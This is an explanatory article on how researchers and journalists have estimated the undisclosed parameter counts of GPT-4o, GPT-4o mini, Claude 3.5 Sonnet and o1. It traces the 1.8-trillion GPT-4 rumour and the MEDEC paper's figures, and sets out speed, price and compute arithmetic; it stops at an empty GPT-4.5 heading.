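# Outside estimates of the parameter counts of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and GPT-4.5

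## What a parameter count is and when companies stopped publishing it

A language model's parameter count is how many adjustable numbers it contains, and is the usual measure of its size. OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish this count for the main models they released in 2024 and early 2025. Researchers, analysts and journalists have tried to estimate it for OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1 and GPT-4.5 and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the published figures are copied from public articles. Others are inferred from how fast and cheaply a company can run the model, or from how many obscure facts the model reproduces. All of them are estimates, and some differ widely.

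A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce the next token, a computer converts the text so far into long lists of numbers, then multiplies and adds those numbers in each of the model's layers in turn. The parameters are the numbers it multiplies them by. Training adjusts the parameters a little at a time, using a huge quantity of text, so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. The company can then serve the model, which means running it to answer users' requests. Companies bill by the token. OpenAI's launch post *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) equates a million tokens with roughly 2,500 pages of a standard book.

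### Total and active parameters

A dense model uses every parameter to process every token, so one number describes its size. A mixture-of-experts model has many parallel parts, called experts, and uses only a few of them for any one token. Its size is therefore described by two numbers, the total parameters it stores and the active parameters that process a given token.

A model's total parameter count can be much larger than the number of parameters active for each token. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2024) reports that its model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters and count them.

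Nearly all of the difference sits in the experts. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) breaks the model down layer by layer. The first three layers are dense. From the fourth layer on, each layer contains 257 experts, and by the dimensions in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* the sum for one such layer goes like this:

- one expert: 3 × 7,168 × 2,048 ≈ 44 million parameters
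- all the experts in the layer: 257 × 44 million ≈ 11.3 billion parameters
- the whole layer, with everything else in it: about 11.5 billion parameters

When a token arrives at the layer, the model computes a score for each of 256 experts, runs only the few with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs in proportion to the scores. The 257th expert handles every token. Subtracting the parameters outside the experts from DeepSeek's 37 billion active parameters, and dividing the rest among the layers, leaves room for about nine of the 257 experts per layer.

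Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, shows how much the choice of count affects a comparison with DeepSeek-V3. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024), a newsletter issue from the research group Epoch AI, lists Llama 3.3 70B as a dense model with 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 is almost ten times as big by total parameters, but about half as big by active parameters. Which count matters depends on the purpose. The total determines how much memory the model needs (about 1,250 gigabytes for DeepSeek-V3, at two bytes per parameter), while the active count determines roughly how much arithmetic each token takes. If someone quotes a size for a model like this without saying which count it is, readers could misread it by a factor of 18.

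Mixture-of-experts models are now common. The chip maker NVIDIA found that the ten highest-ranked open models on one independent leaderboard all used this design. Some developers now put both the total and active parameter counts in a model's name. NVIDIA describes Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, for example, as having 2.4 trillion total parameters and 95 billion active ones.

### The GPT-4 report

OpenAI used to publish its models' sizes. GPT-1, from 2018, had 117 million parameters, and GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion. GPT-3 was a dense model, so all of its parameters were active.

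That changed with GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives many exam scores but withholds the model's size, along with the rest of its architecture, the hardware, the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations spent on training), the dataset construction and the training method. OpenAI cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons. It confirms that GPT-4 is a Transformer, the standard design for language models, and that it trained the model on public and licensed data and then tuned it with human feedback. It also says it plans to share more technical detail with outside parties who can advise on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. The report's graphs plot training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so they don't reveal the absolute amount.

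Fortune (2023) interviewed several of the OpenAI researchers who built GPT-4, and they also did not disclose its size, its exact training data, the number of chips used or the carbon footprint.

Some outsiders did not believe that OpenAI withheld the details partly for safety. In *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, an article for the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, Patel and Wong (2023) argued that OpenAI kept the design closed because other companies could replicate it. They expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and several others to match GPT-4 in the near term. Their claim about OpenAI's motive is hard to test, but it is at least compatible with what OpenAI wrote, since the company named competition first.

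With no official number, people guessed, and the early guesses were far apart. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) used the performance curve in OpenAI's report to estimate that GPT-4 had on the order of 17 trillion parameters. The estimate assumed that GPT-4 followed the scaling laws (formulas linking a model's size, data and compute to its accuracy) that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, and that accuracy on computer code is comparable to accuracy on ordinary language. In the same month, a Semafor news article, *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023), put GPT-4 at 1 trillion. Semafor had spoken to eight people familiar with OpenAI's history, but the article, which is about a boardroom feud, gives the figure in one sentence without attributing it to a source. OpenAI declined to comment.

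### Where the figure of 1.8 trillion comes from

The commonly repeated estimate of about 1.8 trillion total parameters came out that summer. George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, said on the podcast Latent Space that GPT-4 was a mixture of eight parts with 220 billion parameters each. That adds up to 1.76 trillion. Hotz gave no source and claimed only to know "some rough numbers on the weights and stuff".

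The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, dates the leak to 20 June 2023 and reports that Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the machine-learning software PyTorch who worked at Meta, backed it up later that day. In the post, which The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) reproduces, Chintala claimed only that he "might have heard the same", and guessed that people pass such information around but don't want to say it aloud. Many readers took this as confirmation, but Chintala and the leaker may well have heard the rumour from the same source.

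The SemiAnalysis article of 10 July gave a more detailed account. Patel and Wong say they gathered their information "from many sources", which they do not name. In the free part of the article, they say only that GPT-4 has more than 1 trillion parameters and does not use all of them at once. The details were restricted to paying subscribers but soon leaked. According to The Decoder's summary of the leak, GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion total parameters in 120 layers, with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of which process each token. Summaries that circulated online put the active count at about 280 billion.

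The two accounts agree on the total, but Hotz divides it into eight parts of 220 billion parameters and SemiAnalysis into sixteen of 111 billion. Two experts of 111 billion make 222 billion, so Hotz may have given the combined size of the two active experts as the size of one. If so, both accounts probably go back to the same original information, which somebody garbled. This would make the total somewhat more believable, but it would also mean that there are fewer independent sources than it seems.

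Patel and Wong also offer a technical argument that does not depend on their sources. To generate a token, a dense model has to move all of its parameters from memory to the processor. They calculate that even eight of NVIDIA's H100 chips could not do this for a dense model of 1 trillion parameters at 33 tokens per second, which is about what a very fast reader needs. Yet OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at reading speed on older chips, for $0.06 per 1,000 tokens. So if GPT-4 has more than a trillion parameters, it must leave most of them unused for each token. This is a good argument that a model of that size would have to be a mixture of experts. It does little to establish GPT-4's total, because a much smaller dense model could also have reached reading speed.

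Jensen Huang, chief executive of NVIDIA, whose chips OpenAI uses, was the best-placed person to repeat the number in public. In a keynote in March 2024, he said that the latest OpenAI model had approximately 1.8 trillion parameters, according to the transcript that Rex 五四三 posted as *黃仁勳講稿*. Huang did not name the model in that sentence, but AIwire (2024), a trade publication, reported it as GPT-4. NVIDIA also uses a model that it calls "GPT-MoE-1.8T" in its performance comparisons. As a supplier to OpenAI, Huang could easily know the real figure. But he was doing rough arithmetic on a stage, eight months after the leak had made 1.8 trillion common knowledge in the industry, and may have just been repeating the leaked number.

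OpenAI made no statement when the rumour broke and does not appear to have confirmed the 1.8 trillion figure since. The order of magnitude is probably right, because several well-connected people gave compatible numbers and a mixture-of-experts design would explain how OpenAI could serve such a large model. The second digit is much less certain. Erdil takes the 1.8 trillion as given and estimates GPT-4o's size as a fraction of it, so if GPT-4 had 1.2 trillion total parameters, the GPT-4o estimate would also fall by a third.

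People estimate parameter counts because many other quantities depend on them. Training compute is roughly proportional to active parameters times training tokens, as Erdil notes, and Huang cited the 1.8 trillion figure to calculate training compute. ZDNET's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unveils next-gen 'Blackwell' chip family at GTC* gives his result as 30 billion quadrillion operations, or about a thousand years of work for a chip that performs a quadrillion per second. Using GPT-4's leaked total parameter count instead of its active count would inflate the estimate of its training compute more than sixfold. Serving costs also depend on size, because chips have to keep reading parameters from memory, and so does energy use. TechInformed, a technology news site, says mixture-of-experts designs use less computation and energy than dense ones. Forecasters use parameter counts to plot trends. Erdil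 calculates that if growth had continued at the pace that led from GPT-3 to GPT-4, there would have been models with close to 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024, but argues that the leading models had in fact become smaller than GPT-4. Both the projection and the comparison depend on a figure for GPT-4 that OpenAI never published.

### The five models

The table gives launch prices in US dollars per million tokens. Input tokens are the ones a customer sends to the model, and output tokens are the ones the model generates.

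| Model | Developer | Release date | Input price | Output price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | $5.00 | $15.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | $3.00 | $15.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | 18 July 2024 | $0.15 | $0.60 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 (preview); 5 December 2024 (full version) | $15.00 | $60.00 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 27 February 2025 (preview) | $75.00 | $150.00 |

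The programmer and blogger Simon Willison compared the first two models' prices on the day Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out (Willison, in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*). In a later post, Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI was charging $150 and $600 for a version called o1-pro, ten times the price of o1 and its preview, which means o1 was priced at $15 and $60.

In August 2024 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o below the launch price, at $2.50 for input and $10 for output. The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts GPT-4o prices and quadruples output tokens* attributed the cut to growing competition. The new version may have been cheaper to run, or OpenAI may have accepted a smaller profit, and the price list alone doesn't show which. Anyone inferring the model's size from its price therefore has to specify which price they used. Erdil, writing in December, used the lower one.

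The developers gave a few hints about size without giving numbers. OpenAI called GPT-4o mini a "small model" in its launch post. Anthropic said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran at the speed and cost of its mid-tier model, Claude 3 Sonnet, whose parameter count it had not published either. The newsletter article *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* lists GPT-4.5's parameter count as undisclosed and calls the model OpenAI's biggest to date, but doesn't specify whether that means total or active parameters.

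## The MEDEC paper's figures and where they came from

A widely repeated set of size figures for these models comes from a paper about medical records. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 3,848 clinical texts, about half of them with one deliberately inserted error, and tests how well language models and doctors find and correct the errors. Three of the seven authors work at Microsoft and four at the University of Washington.

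In describing the models they tested, the authors put an approximate parameter count next to most of them:

| Model | Parameters in MEDEC |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | ~8 billion |
| o1-mini | ~100 billion |
| ChatGPT | ~175 billion |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ~175 billion |
| GPT-4o | ~200 billion |
| o1-preview | ~300 billion |
| GPT-4 | ~1.76 trillion |

The MEDEC paper doesn't specify whether its figures are for total or active parameters. The GPT-4 figure must be a total, because it matches the total in Hotz's account of a mixture-of-experts model. The others could be either. The list has no figure for the full version of o1 or for GPT-4.5, which was not out yet. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the list is the October 2024 update, not the version Anthropic launched in June.

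The MEDEC paper makes almost no use of the model sizes in its argument. It uses them to sort one results table into small models (7–8 billion parameters), large ones (about 100–300 billion) and GPT-4. Its main findings are that Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected errors better than the other models and that two doctors did better still. Neither finding depends on the sizes, so there was little reason to check them carefully.

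### Three versions of the paper

In the first version, from December 2024, Ben Abacha and colleagues give the full list and call most of the figures estimates. In the revision of 3 January 2025, they keep the numbers but add a much stronger warning. They write that the sizes were "mined from public articles only" and that they "cannot vouch for their accuracy". They include the sizes, they explain, only to put the models' performance in context. A footnote links to five web pages.

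The final, peer-reviewed version of the MEDEC paper came out in Findings of the ACL in July 2025. Ben Abacha and colleagues had removed the sizes from the model list and the size headings from the results table, and they don't explain why. The only size left is in the name of a small Microsoft model, Phi-3-7B. They give no size even for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model they had added to the comparison, although its size is public. Anyone who cites MEDEC for the size of GPT-4o is therefore citing an earlier draft.

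### Tracing the numbers

Four of the footnote's five links lead to LifeArchitect (the website of the AI consultant Alan Thompson), the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, and the sites Hashtechwave and Fello AI. The fifth is a shortened address that hides its destination. The MEDEC paper doesn't match figures to links, so tracing each figure to its source is partly guesswork.

GPT-4's figure is the easiest to trace. Thompson (2024), in *o1*, and Romero (2024), in the Algorithmic Bridge article *OpenAI o1*, both state as fact that GPT-4 has 1.76 trillion parameters, which is the total from the 2023 rumour.

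The 200 billion for GPT-4o probably comes from Thompson's page too. There it is an assumption. Thompson writes, "If GPT-4o is 200B Dense, then o1 could also be 200B Dense", and warns that this part of the analysis rests on "bold assumptions" and "no inside information". Thompson was trying to work out how large an ordinary model would have to be to perform as well as o1, which spends extra computation on reasoning before it answers. The calculation runs as follows:

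- Assume that o1 has 200 billion parameters and is dense.
- Multiply by 14, because researchers at Google DeepMind and UC Berkeley had found that extra computation at answering time could, on some problems, let a model outperform one 14 times larger. This gives 2.8 trillion.
- Multiply by 5, Thompson's rule for converting a dense model into an equivalent mixture-of-experts model. This gives 14 trillion.

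The 200 billion figure is an input to the calculation, and no later step tests it. In the price comparisons on the same page, Thompson leaves the parameter column blank for GPT-4o.

Thompson still lists GPT-4o at 200 billion total parameters. Thompson (2026) describes the general method, which combines prices, benchmark scores, the supply of computing power, comparisons with open models, rumours and private contacts at several labs. Each estimate is the middle of a range. A listed 2 trillion means roughly 1 to 3 trillion, so 200 billion would mean roughly 100 to 300 billion. The best evidence for the method is that Thompson had put xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4 at about 3 trillion total parameters each before the company's chief executive gave that figure in November 2025. This counts as one correct estimate because both models share the same 3-trillion-parameter base. Thompson was also helped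 by xAI's disclosure of how many chips it had for training. The Grok estimate is therefore only modest support for the GPT-4o figure, for which Thompson's 2024 page shows no derivation.

The figures for o1-preview and o1-mini must come from somewhere else. Thompson suggests 200 billion for o1, not 300 billion, and the free part of Romero's article has no size for either model. Hashtechwave is the most likely source, because its page's address contains both models' names. Romero guesses that OpenAI probably based o1-mini on GPT-4o mini. If so, the two should be about the same size, yet MEDEC's figure for o1-mini is more than twelve times its figure for GPT-4o mini. And if OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, MEDEC's figures of 300 billion for o1-preview and 200 billion for GPT-4o can't both be right. The list looks like a collection of separate guesses by different people.

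The figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the most suspicious. It is 175 billion, the same as GPT-3's, and it would be quite a coincidence if Anthropic had built a model of that size four years later. The MEDEC paper may have taken the figure from the Fello AI page, which, judging by its address, is a general introduction to Claude. Such introductions were often careless about sizes. Tech.co's *What Is Claude AI and Anthropic?*, for example, describes Claude as trained on "over 137 billion text and code parameters", which confuses a model's parameters with its training text. It also gives 175 billion for the free version of ChatGPT.

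MEDEC gives the same 175 billion parameters for ChatGPT. This figure probably did come from GPT-3, since the final version of the paper cites the GPT-3 paper next to ChatGPT's name. But the model in its reference list is GPT-3.5 Turbo, a later model whose size OpenAI had not published.

MEDEC also makes other mistakes in its model list. It gives GPT-4o mini the version label "gpt-4o-2024-05-13", which belongs to GPT-4o and contains that model's release date. The two models have different scores in the results, so both were probably tested and only the label is wrong. The final version still has this error. The January table also puts Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in the group of about 100–300 billion parameters, although the model list has no figure for it. These mistakes don't cast much doubt on the medical results, but they suggest that nobody checked the model descriptions closely.

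### GPT-4o mini and the figure of 8 billion

GPT-4o mini is the only model in the list whose size OpenAI hinted at. When it was released in July 2024, OpenAI told the news site TechCrunch that it was roughly the size of Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, according to *Mini but Mighty*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The article adds that OpenAI gave no information about the model's architecture.

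Of the three models that OpenAI named, only Llama 3 8B had a published parameter count, which is probably why other people listed GPT-4o mini at 8 billion parameters. But OpenAI was placing GPT-4o mini in a tier of small, cheap models, and one model in a tier can be several times the size of another.

Google sold a model called Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B alongside the ordinary Gemini 1.5 Flash, and LLM Stats' *Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B vs GPT-4o mini Comparison* (2026) lists the 8B model at about half the price of GPT-4o mini. The name "8B" would have made little sense if the ordinary Flash had also had 8 billion parameters. So at least one of the models that OpenAI called similar in size to GPT-4o mini was probably well above 8 billion, and GPT-4o mini may be too. GPT-4o mini may also be a mixture-of-experts model, in which case OpenAI could have meant either its total or its active parameters. OpenAI's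 comparison is good evidence that GPT-4o mini is small by the standards of 2024, but it doesn't show whether the model has 8 billion parameters or, say, 20 billion.

### Whether Microsoft leaked the sizes

Some readers took the MEDEC list for a leak, and they had some reason to. Three Microsoft employees helped write the paper, and Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud service, so some of its employees must know how much memory the models take up.

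However, those three work on health applications, where they would have no obvious need to know the size of GPT-4o. The paper also names its sources, and at least two of the figures, 1.76 trillion and 200 billion, appear on a cited page that went online three months before the paper. The paper called most of the figures estimates from the beginning, which weakens the suspicion that the footnote was added in the revision to cover for a leak. It would also be odd for a leak to include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since Anthropic was a competitor of OpenAI and Microsoft had no known inside access to Anthropic's models in 2024. The simplest explanation is the one the paper gives, that the numbers came from the web.

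Other Microsoft researchers had a similar experience a year earlier. *CodeFusion* (Singh, Cambronero and colleagues, 2023) introduced a small model for writing computer code and compared it with much larger ones, including ChatGPT, which it listed at 20 billion parameters. The researchers posted the paper on 26 October 2023. People were surprised that ChatGPT might be so small, and the number spread quickly. Singh withdrew the paper on 30 October.

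According to the withdrawal notice, Singh and colleagues withdrew the paper because it contained "inappropriately sourced conjecture" about ChatGPT's parameter count. They had relied on a single web article without citing it, and had no direct knowledge of the figure. The article was a Forbes piece from February 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo. xdots (2023), a Korean blogger, noticed that the copy of the paper on Microsoft's website listed ChatGPT's size as "Unknown". The rest of the research was apparently unaffected, since Singh still presented it at a major conference that year (*EMNLP 2023 Oral Presentation for CODEFUSION*).

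Microsoft's reason for removing the 20 billion figure was easy to check, because the Forbes article was public and contained the number. This is evidence against the common suspicion that the figure was true and Microsoft had made up the reason, though a company in that position might well make one up. The MEDEC list is further evidence against inside knowledge in either case. Two groups of Microsoft researchers, fourteen months apart, listed ChatGPT at 20 billion and 175 billion parameters. At least one group was badly wrong, and both wrote that they had relied on public articles.

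### How the figures spread

Almost a year after the withdrawal, Thompson's page on o1 still gave 20 billion parameters as the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo, "as revealed in a paper" that Microsoft had quickly withdrawn. The page did not mention that the researchers had disowned the number. MEDEC then cited this page as a source, though its own figure for ChatGPT was about nine times as large.

Thompson says Apple also used his website, LifeArchitect, as its primary source for model sizes in a September 2024 paper. Readers will give a number more weight in a paper from Apple or Microsoft than on a consultant's website, even if the researchers copied it from that website without verifying it.

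In online discussions, people have quoted the 200 billion figure for GPT-4o as a size that Microsoft leaked, and have pointed out that Epoch AI's separate estimate, published two weeks before MEDEC, was also about 200 billion. Epoch AI's agreement with Thompson may support the figure, depending on how good Epoch AI's calculation is. MEDEC should not count as a third estimate, because it contains no original estimates.

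OpenAI and Anthropic have not confirmed the MEDEC figures, but neither appears to have publicly denied them. Reports that the labs dispute the figures are common but seem to be mistaken. The labs' silence is weak evidence in either direction. A company that wants to keep a model's size secret has a good reason to ignore even a wrong number, because each denial would help outsiders narrow down the right one.

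## Estimates from serving speed, price and training compute

Erdil calculated an estimate of about 200 billion total parameters for GPT-4o. OpenAI can keep a model's size secret, but anyone can measure its speed and look up its price, which both depend partly on size.

### The speed limit

The chips have to read the model's parameters from memory again for every token, so one user can't receive tokens faster than this:

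maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chips can read. NVIDIA's H200 chip reads 4.8 terabytes per second, so eight of them read 38.4. If each parameter takes up one byte, the limits for two dense models are:

- 200 billion parameters: 38.4 ÷ 0.2 ≈ 190 tokens per second
- 1.8 trillion parameters: 38.4 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 21 tokens per second

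(The second case is only an illustration, because eight H200s don't have enough memory to hold 1.8 trillion parameters.)

Adding chips speeds up generation because each chip has less to read, but the chips must also exchange results several times in every layer. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, shows that this communication eventually cancels the gain. As a rule of thumb, the achievable speed of a dense model falls with the square root of its size, so a model four times as large runs half as fast. Given 400 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B, the rule predicts 135 for a 70-billion-parameter model and 56 for a 405-billion-parameter one. Erdil found that the fastest companies serving models of those sizes on NVIDIA chips reached roughly those speeds.

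A mixture-of-experts model is harder to place. If it serves one user, the chips read only the active parameters. If it serves many users at once, their tokens go to different experts, and the chips end up reading most of the model. Suppose each token uses one expert in eight, as in the leaked description of GPT-4, and that the choices are random. By Erdil's formula, the share of the experts that the chips must read is 1 − (7/8)^b, where b is the number of requests they process together:

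- 1 request: 12.5%
- 8 requests: 66%
- 32 requests: 99%

A mixture-of-experts model serving many requests at once reads almost as much from memory as a dense model of the same total size, but the amount of arithmetic still depends only on its active parameters. A size inferred from speed therefore falls between the active and total parameter counts, and where it falls depends on how many requests the company groups together.

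### From speed to cost

The same grouping largely determines the cost:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the chips ÷ tokens generated per hour × 1,000,000

Eight H200s at $3 an hour each cost $24 an hour. If they serve the dense 200-billion-parameter model to a single user at 190 tokens per second, they generate 684,000 tokens an hour, at a cost of about $35 per million tokens. That is more than three times what OpenAI charged for GPT-4o in late 2024. If the same chips serve 50 users at 100 tokens per second each, they generate 18 million tokens an hour and the cost drops to $1.33 per million, because the chips read the parameters once for the whole group. Outsiders can see the speed and the price but not how many users are served together.

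### Erdil's estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In December 2024 OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100–150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. Its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, reached about 55 tokens per second at most and cost $30. Erdil used an internal Epoch AI model to plot speed against cost for GPT-4 and scaled-down copies of it, running on H200s at $3 an hour. GPT-4o had to be about an eighth of GPT-4's size to run comfortably above 100 tokens per second and still leave OpenAI a profit. Taking GPT-4 to have 1.8 trillion parameters, that is 225 billion, which Erdil rounds to around 200 billion total parameters. Erdil says this could "easily" be off by a factor of 2, which gives a range of 100–400 billion.

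Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran at only about 60 tokens per second and cost $15 per million output tokens. Erdil thought a very well optimised system might just break even serving GPT-4 at that speed and price. Anthropic presumably charged well above its costs, so Sonnet should be much smaller than GPT-4. It also slowed down very little with 100,000 tokens of context. From this, Erdil guessed that Sonnet had around 400 billion parameters.

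Two months later, in *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025), Epoch AI kept both figures and also considered GPT-4o's active parameters. A copy of GPT-4 at one-eighth scale would have about 35 billion active parameters. Epoch AI assumed 100 billion active out of 400 billion total, deliberately aiming high to avoid underestimating the energy use.

Epoch AI gave no number for GPT-4o mini, but thought it was significantly smaller than GPT-4o because it cost less than a tenth as much. If size were proportional to output price, Erdil's estimate of 200 billion for GPT-4o would make GPT-4o mini 8 billion using GPT-4o's launch price, or 12 billion using its later price. The 8 billion figure matches the popular one, but that may well be a coincidence. As Epoch AI points out, OpenAI could take a different profit margin on each model, and it could also save money by serving a model slowly. GPT-4o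 mini was rather slow for a small model.

### How the method does on models of known size

In a 2025 paper, Erdil calculated speeds and costs for two open-weight models and for GPT-4 as described in leaks. These figures can be used to test the earlier estimates. The paper has no new figures for GPT-4o or Sonnet. The costs cover only the chips, H100s at $2 an hour.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
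|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 116 | $1.10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 61 | $1.31 |
| GPT-4 (leaked design) | 1.8 trillion | 280 billion | 61 | $4.53 |

DeepSeek-V3 is served at speeds within GPT-4o's range and at about a ninth of its price. An estimate of DeepSeek-V3's total parameter count based only on speed and price, and assuming GPT-4's ratio of active to total parameters, would have been far too low. If GPT-4o has a similarly small fraction of active parameters, it could have 671 billion parameters in total, as DeepSeek-V3 does, which is well outside Erdil's range.

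The estimate for Sonnet is weaker. Erdil calculates that GPT-4 could run at Sonnet's speed for less than a third of Sonnet's price, so Anthropic could have served a model as large as GPT-4 and kept about 70% of the revenue. Sonnet's speed and price therefore don't rule out 1.8 trillion parameters, and the 400 billion estimate depends heavily on Anthropic's assumed profit margin.

These calculations assume speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model then reads its parameters once for several tokens, and can exceed the simple speed limit. Erdil calculates that this doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at a given cost. Storing each parameter of Llama 3 70B in one byte instead of two raises the efficient speed from 83 to 99 tokens per second and nearly halves the cost. OpenAI and Anthropic don't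 say which of these methods they use. Under the square-root rule, an estimator who misses a doubling of speed would put a model's parameter count at a quarter of its true value.

Actual prices are also hard to interpret. Epoch AI reports that companies charged an average of $3.50 per million output tokens for Llama 3.1 405B. If GPT-4o's size were proportional to its $10 price, it would be a dense model with more than a trillion parameters, which could hardly run at 100 tokens per second. The price comparison in The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It’s OpenAI’s Biggest Bet Yet* lists DeepSeek-V3 at only $0.50 to $1.00, although it has many more total parameters than Llama 3.1 405B.

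Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service*, compared the prices of large open-weight models with their total and active parameter counts and found that neither count was enough to explain the prices. They also found that choosing among the companies that offered DeepSeek-V3.2 gave speeds about 90% higher on average than using DeepSeek's own service. Several of the researchers work for a company that sells this kind of switching, but it is hard to dispute that the same model can run at very different speeds depending on who serves it.

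In the most careful test of timing, *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent long prompts to open-weight models and measured the time until the first token. They fitted a formula to models of known size and used it to estimate the size of others. For models above 3 billion parameters, their estimates were off by about 53% on average, even when they supplied the correct width of the model (the number of values that represent each token). The largest model they tried had 30 billion parameters, and they did not test mixture-of-experts models in commercial use. Given errors this large under controlled conditions, estimating GPT-4o's parameter count to within a factor of 2 looks optimistic.

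### Training compute and Sonnet's cost

Training compute offers a separate check, through a standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the sum of two operations per parameter to process each token and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter. For Llama 3.1 405B, Epoch AI calculates 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the model's published size and its training text of about 15.6 trillion tokens.

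For GPT-4o, whose training data is secret, Epoch AI infers the training compute from benchmark scores and also gets 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If GPT-4o has 35 billion active parameters, the formula gives about 180 trillion training tokens, over ten times as many as Llama used. With 100 billion active parameters, it gives 63 trillion. GPT-4o therefore probably has more active parameters than a one-eighth-scale copy of GPT-4 would, unless OpenAI used much less compute than Epoch estimates. The number of active parameters does not determine the total parameter count.

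For Claude 3.5 Sonnet there is a statement from the company itself. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described Sonnet as a "mid-sized model" that cost "a few $10M's to train" (Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*). Willison had not seen these details anywhere before. A rough conversion into compute, taking $30 million as the cost, goes like this:

- At $2 per hour, $30 million pays for 15 million hours on an H100.
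- An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. In training, companies often achieve 30–50% of that, so take 40%.
- The total is about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

With that much compute, Anthropic could have trained a model with 400 billion active parameters on 9 trillion tokens, which would fit Erdil's guess if Sonnet is dense. It could also have trained one with 175 billion, the figure in MEDEC, on 20 trillion tokens, or one with GPT-4's 280 billion on 13 trillion. All three are reasonable amounts of text. Amodei's statement makes an active count in the trillions unlikely, but it doesn't help choose among the sizes people have proposed. "Mid-sized" probably means only that Sonnet was the middle model in Anthropic's range.

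Amodei also wrote that Anthropic did not use a larger or more expensive model in any way to train Sonnet, "contrary to some rumors". The rumour, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*, was that Anthropic had trained it on text from an unreleased model, Opus 3.5. Amodei's denial contradicts Erdil's guess that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were both probably distilled. Amodei had a motive to make Sonnet look cheap, since he was arguing that DeepSeek's low costs were not exceptional. But his denial is specific and he was in a position to know, so Erdil was probably wrong about Sonnet. This does not affect Erdil's estimate of 400 billion parameters, because he derived it from speed and price and used distillation only to explain how small models could perform so well.

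### Whether o1 uses GPT-4o's base model

o1 may well be the same size as GPT-4o, although its price could suggest a much larger model. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, six times the price of GPT-4o at the time.

To make a reasoning model, a company first trains an ordinary language model, the base, and then uses reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for correct results) to teach it to reason at length before answering. Amodei wrote that all companies were still spending little on the second stage. This stage adjusts the base's existing parameters, so o1 has the same number of parameters as its base.

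Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI built its early reasoning models on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The timing supports this. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 from about May to September 2024, so GPT-4.5 could hardly have been the base of a model released on 12 September. GPT-4o was the best model OpenAI had released by then. This evidence is circumstantial, though, and would also fit an unreleased base model. If the presumption is right, Erdil's estimate for GPT-4o also applies to o1.

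Thompson treats Erdil's figure as outside support for an estimate of about 200 billion parameters for o1. But Erdil was estimating GPT-4o, so his figure supports the o1 estimate only if the two models share a base model.

o1's price is a poor guide to its size. The best evidence is o1-pro, for which OpenAI charged ten times as much per token, even though Epoch AI says it is the same model with more computation per answer. The venture-capital firm a16z also notes that GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, cost $60 at launch, the same as o1, and so did GPT-4.

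Long reasoning can also raise the cost of generating each token. A model stores intermediate results for every earlier token and has to read them back for each new one. These results are specific to one user's request, so grouping requests doesn't spread the cost of reading them, as it does for the parameters. Erdil calculates that for Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, reading them costs about $6 per million output tokens once the text reaches 100,000 tokens. Most o1 answers are much shorter. In an informal test of five questions, Epoch AI found that o1 generated about 1,400 tokens on average and GPT-4o 540. The extra reading adds little cost at those lengths, so if the two models share a base, a large part of the sixfold price difference was probably profit. OpenAI had little competition in reasoning models in 2024 and could charge more for o1.

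### GPT-4.5

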